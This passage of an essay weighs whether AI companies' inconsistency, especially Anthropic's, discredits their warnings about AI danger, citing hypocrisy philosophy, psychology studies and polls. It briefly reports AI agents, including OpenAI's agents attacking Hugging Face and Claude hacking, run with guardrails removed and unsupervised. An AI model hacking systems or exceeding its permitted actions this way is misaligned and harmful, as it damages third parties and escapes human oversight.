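A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that, from everything else you have read, you think there is a 30% chance that advanced AI is extremely dangerous. An honest expert would warn you 80% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't, so his warning should raise your estimate to 63%. If you then learn that he would have said the same thing either way, you should go back to 30%. You have no reason to go lower, because a warning he would have given either way isn't evidence against the danger.

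Hypocrisy can even support the hypocrite's claim. Scientific American's *The Truth about Hypocrisy* points out that the father who warns about addiction smokes because he is addicted. Aikin calls this kind of reversal "tu quoque judo." Anthropic can likewise cite the fact that it hasn't stopped as evidence for its claim that competition makes it very hard for one company to stop. But this supports only the claim about competition, not the claim that AI might kill everyone. The argument is also suspiciously convenient, since a company racing out of pure greed could use it too.

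### What conduct says about belief

Aikin sets three conditions that conduct has to meet before it counts as good evidence of insincerity.

An inconsistency shows a double standard only if the circumstances are similar. A father who sends his small child to bed at 7:30 and stays up late himself has no double standard, because adults need less sleep. Amodei mostly asks for all developers to slow down together, so the fact that Anthropic hasn't slowed down much on its own is weak evidence that he doesn't mean it.

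The conduct must also be regular, because a vegetarian who once ate ribs may still be sincere. And it must be close in time to the words. An atheist who was an altar boy thirty years ago has changed his mind. Altman may also have changed his in the two years between asking for licences and calling government approval disastrous, although he never explained the change well.

The draft bill does badly on two of the three conditions. It dealt with the same federal law as the June promise and came only four months later. One draft doesn't establish a habit, but the company had also resisted parts of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act.

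This is fairly good evidence against the belief that Anthropic wants governments to have strong powers over it. It is hardly evidence about whether Anthropic's leaders fear AI, because plenty of people fear a technology and also dislike regulators. Critics who conclude from it that the leaders don't fear AI have to explain Coxon's testimony and costly signals such as the lost Pentagon contract.

A proven inconsistency may not be hypocrisy. Isserow and Klein observe that most people are sometimes inconsistent because they change their views or give in to temptation. Aikin adds that a hypocrite holds himself up as a model, which Anthropic does when it talks of a race to the top but xAI mostly doesn't do.

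### Who else gives the warning

Discrediting AI companies would do less harm to the case that AI is dangerous because people outside those companies also see a danger. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, said in late 2024 that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent. Yoshua Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI. In October 2025 both men backed a ban that would not enrich any frontier developer. They signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

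Many less famous researchers are worried too. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5%. Only about 15% of those invited took part, some respondents work for AI companies, and Katja Grace, who led the survey, favours a halt herself. The figure is also three years old. Still, a wish to help Anthropic sell shares seems unlikely to explain the answers of thousands of researchers.

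These experts aren't fully independent of one another. In the earlier example, a second expert who had reached his view separately would raise your estimate from 63% to 87%, while one who repeated the first would leave it at 63%. Hinton, Bengio and Amodei know each other's arguments well, so the strength of their agreement as evidence falls between these two cases. Some computer scientists with no commercial stake in AI disagree with them and think the fear of extinction is nonsense.

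The warning doesn't depend on Amodei's honesty. A reader who distrusts every AI company can ignore them all and still find a serious case for it. The companies add inside knowledge of unreleased models, and their honesty about those models matters a great deal because hardly anyone else can check their claims.

### Losing the right to criticise

Philosophers call the right to blame someone for a wrong "standing," and a person may lack it even when his criticism is correct. R. Jay Wallace, the moral philosopher who signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, argued in 2010 that we all have an interest in avoiding blame because it is unpleasant. On his account, a hypocrite blames others for a fault he shares while protecting himself from blame, which treats their interests as less important than his own and so denies that people are moral equals.

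Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, build on this with the case of Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on the law school entrance test. Jeff scolds Kate, and she asks who he is to blame her. Her question would lose its force if Jeff blamed himself as well. So Jeff is a hypocrite because he has a "differential blaming disposition," not because he cheated too. Someone with this disposition tends to blame others but not themselves for the same fault, without a good reason for the difference.

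Their argument for lost standing starts from the claim that everyone has the right to blame wrongdoers because everyone is equal as a person. Someone who exempts himself from blame for cheating rejects that equality where cheating is concerned. A person who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right, just as a son who disowns his parents can't return years later to claim a son's inheritance.

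The philosopher Macalester Bell isn't persuaded that hypocrites lose the right to blame others. Petty and arrogant people also blame others badly, she says, and nobody thinks they lose that right. She adds that we can learn from the criticism of corrupt people. Fritz and Miller answer that an arrogant person needn't exempt himself from blame, and that whether blame is useful is a separate question from whether someone has a right to give it. The second answer works, but in giving it they concede that a hypocrite's criticism can still be useful, which is what matters most to the public. If a hypocrite's criticism of an AI company is correct and useful, regulators should act on it whether or not he has the right to blame the company.

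A different objection concerns weak-willed people. Fritz and Miller describe Nina, who keeps lying and feels awful every time. On their account, she may blame other liars because she blames herself just as much. Rossi, in *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy*, finds their theory inadequate and bases his own on how committed people are to the rules they invoke. Nina's guilt might not be enough for him if she never did anything about her lying.

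The two theories give different answers when a developer criticises its rivals for racing. If its chief executive says "we are all racing, and we are as much to blame as anyone", Fritz and Miller would let him criticise the others. On Rossi's account, we would also have to ask what he has done to stop. Most chief executives would instead say that their own racing is justified because they are more careful. That could be a good reason to judge their racing differently from their rivals', but only if it is true. The experts who graded Anthropic and OpenAI in the 2026 index rated them equally on existential safety, so Anthropic would have a weak case for blaming OpenAI for racing and a stronger one for blaming xAI.

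The clearest case of unequal blame on Anthropic's record is its response to hacking by AI agents. It treated hacking by OpenAI's agents as a warning to everyone, but at first treated hacking by Claude as a testing mistake. Amodei has since admitted that the company could have handled this better. On Fritz and Miller's account, a hypocrite can regain the standing to blame others by judging himself as he judges them, so Amodei's admission helps if he continues to hold Anthropic to the same standard as other companies.

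But most of what Amodei says isn't blame. "This technology could kill people" is a prediction, and asking Congress for a law that would bind his own company is a request. Neither requires standing, so a critic who proves that Amodei has lost his standing to blame others hasn't answered either one.

Fritz and Miller's argument also applies to people who make exceptions for others. They imagine Olivia, who adores Paige and blames everyone except Paige for lying. They accept that Olivia loses the right to blame anybody for lying, which seems harsh. If they are right, a critic who condemns Anthropic for racing but excuses another developer needs a good reason for the difference. The signers' reason, that Anthropic trades on its reputation for safety, justifies blaming it more for misleading people, but not blaming anyone else less for racing.

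O'Brien and Whelan (2022) argue in *Hypocrisy in Politics* that calling out hypocrisy in politics is worse than the hypocrisy itself. It invites people to dismiss a speaker without considering what he said, and it lumps liars together with people who are merely weak or have had to compromise. When students who held Rhodes scholarships at Oxford campaigned to remove a statue of Cecil Rhodes, some opponents treated the scholarships as if they settled whether the statue should stay. O'Brien and Whelan also argue that democracy requires compromise, so people in politics will often support things they don't fully believe in. Anthropic's lobbyist, Cimino, made a similar point about getting votes in Congress.

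Their argument is a better defense of students than of companies. Calling a firm worth over a trillion dollars a hypocrite won't silence it, and comparing its lobbying with its promises is often the only way to find out what it wants. But they are right about the distraction, because debating whether Amodei is a hypocrite takes time away from debating whether a judge should have to find an "imminent" risk before stopping a model.

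### What hypocrisy costs a speaker

Psychologists have measured how audiences react to hypocrites, though in settings far from AI. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites* (2017) that we dislike hypocrites because, by condemning a fault, they falsely signal that they don't have it.

In the first experiment, 619 people read about behaviour such as athletes taking drugs and students cheating. They thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only if they knew nothing about how he behaved himself. In the third, 451 people rated characters who did something slightly wrong, such as downloading music illegally, soon after a conversation about it. On a sliding scale where higher was better, characters who had said nothing about it averaged 45, those who had denied doing it (liars) 36, and those who had called it wrong (hypocrites) 32. A replication with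 338 people again found the gap between liars and those who had said nothing, but not the smaller gap between liars and hypocrites. That gap had been only about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is too small to detect reliably with 338 people.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to AI companies. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing without condemning it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. Hypocrites who instead confessed to a different, equally serious fault were not judged more leniently for it.

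On this theory, the inconsistency that critics mention most should do Anthropic little harm, because everyone knows that the company builds AI, and its leaders say so while warning about the technology. The theory predicts more anger over things people didn't know, such as a draft bill that became public only through a leak. It also suggests that a vague confession ("we have made mistakes") would help Anthropic less than admitting that it did the particular thing it had condemned in others.

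Candour can also make a person less liked, though. Huppert and colleagues studied people who take a nuanced moral position, for example that lying is sometimes acceptable. In their article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they conclude that hypocrisy hurts a person's standing but that admitting to nuance hurts it more. "Building dangerous AI is wrong unless a careful company does it" is a nuanced position. The public may like an executive who states it less than one who takes a simple position and doesn't keep to it.

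The climate researcher who flies to conferences is a closer parallel to Amodei, since he too warns about a danger he adds to. For *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) had 3,646 Americans read about a talk by a distinguished climate scientist who recommends one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. Someone in the audience asks how much energy he uses at home. In half the versions he has a modest house and a low energy bill, and in the other half he has a large house and a high bill.

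On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the thrifty scientist scored 0.51 and the wasteful one 0.07. The same team's 2016 study had found a bigger drop, from 0.55 to 0.00. Support for the policy fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the policies. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the drop was 0.07 and could have been due to chance. The drop in credibility was 22% of that scale's full range, while the drop in support for the other five policies was about 5% of theirs. The audience therefore committed the *tu quoque* fallacy, but only mildly.

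In another experiment, 1,772 people read about a scientist who had reduced his once-large carbon footprint. Even partial changes, such as better light bulbs and a lower thermostat, restored his credibility to about that of a scientist with a small footprint. In Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (2016), Attari said that researchers, including the study's three authors, needed to work hard at cutting their own emissions.

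This result does not show that a six-week delay restores Anthropic's credibility in the same way. The participants were paid online volunteers, more liberal and better educated than Americans in general, reacting to an invented climate scientist. He earned nothing from his high energy bill, while Anthropic earns billions from the AI it warns about. His house also made no measurable difference to the climate, whereas a frontier developer may speed up the whole field. One difference favors Anthropic, because an AI executive who stopped building models would slowly lose the inside knowledge that makes his warnings worth hearing, while a climate scientist who insulates his attic loses no knowledge of the climate.

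Researchers could test this directly at little expense by showing people the same warning and randomly attributing it to a professor, a company that had just delayed a model, or a company that had just released one. They could then ask separately about the danger and about regulation.

Polls can't isolate the effect of inconsistency, but they show distrust of AI companies alongside strong support for rules. When Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 58% worried more about too little government regulation of AI than too much. In a Gallup survey the following spring, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Both polls came before Coxon's resignation and the leaked bill. They suggest that the public doesn't treat distrust of the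 companies as a reason to dismiss the danger, and may treat it as a reason to regulate them.

### When the builders mean it

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, thinks Anthropic's sincerity is the problem, though nearly everyone else in this dispute counts it in the company's favour. He was responding to what Anthropic's staff wrote after Coxon resigned, including Evan Hubinger's admission that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." He argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, but that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race to it will care less about the damage they do on the way.

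Newport's example is last summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. An ordinary AI agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents with few problems. According to Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the dangerous ones differ because companies gave them hacking tools, removed the model's guardrails, put few limits on their actions and let them run for days unsupervised. He thinks companies could stop developing agents like these while losing almost no revenue. They continue anyway, and he takes this as a sign that something stronger than greed is driving them.

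If Newport is right, a cynic would be safer than a believer, because a believer may ignore the threat of punishment. A driver who speeds for fun slows down when he sees a police car, but one who thinks his passenger is dying may not. Proof that Amodei is perfectly consistent would then be a reason for more concern, since it would show that he is a believer.

Newport's account has weak points. No one at Anthropic threatened anybody, and the company had asked for a way to slow down three months earlier, so Newport is wrong to say that its staff "declared that they have no interest in stopping." He gives no figures for his claim about revenue. Some tests with the guardrails off are necessary, because thieves who stole a model would remove them too. His confidence that language models are many breakthroughs away from superintelligence is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that Anthropic's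 models have been improving nearly twice as fast as before, largely because of AI.

Belief can restrain people as well. A pure cynic would have had little reason to put off a training run eleven days after a successful share sale. But Newport's main point still holds despite these objections, because it doesn't depend on his view of superintelligence. Speeding may be justified if the passenger really is dying, but if he only has indigestion, the driver's sincerity doesn't help the people hit by the car. We can tell from someone's sincerity how hard he will pursue a goal, but we still have to find out whether he is right about it.

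### Trusting someone with power

A failing in one part of life may be weak evidence about another. Aikin's example is William Bennett, who lectured Americans on virtue and turned out to be a gambler. His gambling hardly shows that he was wrong about honesty or courage. When the question is power over AI, the failings that matter are broken commitments and resistance to outside control. Anthropic's dropped promise to pause and its draft bill both qualify. Its habit of launching products that compete with its customers may be unpleasant but is much less relevant.

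Anthropic may have dropped the promise for completely sincere reasons, but anyone who was relying on it is no better protected than if the company had acted out of greed.

But distrusting Anthropic doesn't tell us whom to trust instead. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their own promises to pause, so moving power from Anthropic to them would gain little. Many signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* would answer that no company should have this power. They may well be right, and their view doesn't depend on anyone being a hypocrite. A club can require two signatures on every large cheque without accusing its treasurer of theft. Likewise, legislators can require outside examiners and let a regulator stop a dangerous model without first proving that a chief executive has contradicted himself. If they waited for proof, the companies that say least in public would be the last to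 face checks.
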